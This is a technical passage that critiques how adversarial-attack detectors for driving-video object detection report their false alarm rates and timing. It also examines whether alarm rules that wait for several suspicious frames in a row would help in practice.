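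The running times suggest a much lower rate. On clean video, ADAV takes 2 milliseconds longer per frame than the undefended object detector. If a flagged frame takes 50 milliseconds, that is 34 more than the undefended detector takes. Even if the comparison itself took no time, at most 2/34 of the clean frames, or about 6%, could have gone through the slow second stage. The limit is even lower if the 50 milliseconds is an average over whole attacked videos, because these also contain frames that ADAV didn't flag.

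One possible explanation is that false alarms take less time to process than real ones. If no region of the image stands out, ADAV has nothing to paint over and could skip the second run of the model. But with 19% of frames flagged, for this to hold, each flagged frame could add only about 10 milliseconds, and computing the gradient alone probably takes longer than that.

Another possible explanation is that Mu took a plain average of the speeds. If unflagged frames run at 63 frames a second and flagged ones at 20, that average is 56 when 16% of the frames are flagged, which is close to 19%. A plain average overstates the speed because slow frames take up more of the time. With 19% of frames at 50 milliseconds, the true speed would be about 45 frames a second. The paper doesn't explain how Mu calculated the average, so this is only a guess. Mu may also have timed ADAV on different videos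 or with a different threshold.

The published spread of the scores doesn't fit a 19% rate either, unless real driving produces many more large differences than a normal distribution predicts. This could happen, for example, when the car turns or traffic crosses in front of it.

The false alarm rate is high partly because Mu tuned the thresholds for mAP and gave clean and attacked video equal weight, although a car is unlikely to spend half its time under attack. The precision of 0.83 also depends on about half the test frames being attacked. If only one frame in 10,000 were attacked, ADAV would flag about 2,000 clean frames for each attacked one.

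### Waiting for several suspicious frames

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) bases such a rule on how tracking software works. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame and keeps it for a set number of frames, R, after the object detector loses it. If an attack hides a pedestrian for fewer than R frames, the tracker shouldn't drop the pedestrian, so the attack detector can ignore the attack.

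Their detector runs YOLOv3 on each frame and on a copy with fewer brightness levels, then measures the distance D between the two sets of boxes. The rule raises an alarm if D is above a threshold θ in each of the last R frames. The published formula is

y = Π sgn(Dᵢ − θ),

the product of the signs over the frames. As written, it doesn't work, because two clean frames each contribute −1 and their product is +1. One suspicious frame and two clean ones would raise an alarm, just as three suspicious frames would. An implementation should use 1 for a suspicious frame and 0 for a clean one.

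Li and Velipasalar tested the rule with three frames on video from BDD100K and Cityscapes. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which adds optimised noise, accuracy rose from 72.05% for single frames to 85.37%. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because elsewhere the paper reports about 84% accuracy on both datasets for the same single-frame method against the same attack. The paper does not explain the difference. It gives no false alarm rate for the rule, and its introduction still contains the placeholders "x% FP and x% FN".

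In theory, the rule greatly reduces false alarms. If a check flags 19% of clean frames and its errors are independent, the chance of three false flags in a row is 0.19³, or 0.7%. The chance of five in a row is 0.025%, which works out to about 27 times an hour.

But errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, because low sun, a wet windscreen or a row of cyclists affects many frames in succession. If each false alarm had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of five in a row would be 0.19 × 0.9⁴, or 12%. That is about 500 times higher than with independent errors, and about two-thirds of the original 19%.

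ADAV is especially prone to long runs of false alarms. When a car drives into a tunnel, the next 15 frames may all differ from their references. If each took 50 milliseconds to process, the system would fall a quarter of a second behind the camera. R would have to be at least 16 for the system to ignore such a run, and a car at 50 km/h would then travel about 7 metres before the alarm. ADAV could wait that long because it can keep flagging a patch for as long as its references stay clean.

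The flow check can't require five suspicious frames in a row, because that would remove the three or four alarms it gives when a patch appears. Li and Velipasalar's reasoning also applies only to attacks that have to fool a tracker, so the rule would miss the noise added to every eleventh frame, which caused collisions in simulation.

A looser rule, such as any two suspicious frames in the last 30, would catch these attacks if the check flags each attacked frame. But it reduces false alarms only if the check rarely flags clean frames. If the check flags 1% of clean frames independently, 3.6% of clean 30-frame windows contain two or more flags, which is worse than the original 1%. If it flags 0.1%, the figure drops to 0.04%.

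The choice of rule therefore depends on how long false alarms last, which a builder can measure only on long stretches of clean video. The number of separate incidents per hour is more informative than the share of frames flagged, since 15 flagged frames at a tunnel entrance interrupt the passengers only once. BDD100K contains about 1,100 hours of video, but in 40-second clips. Mu's test used 67 minutes of it as clean video. Nobody appears to have published an hourly false alarm count for any of these checks.
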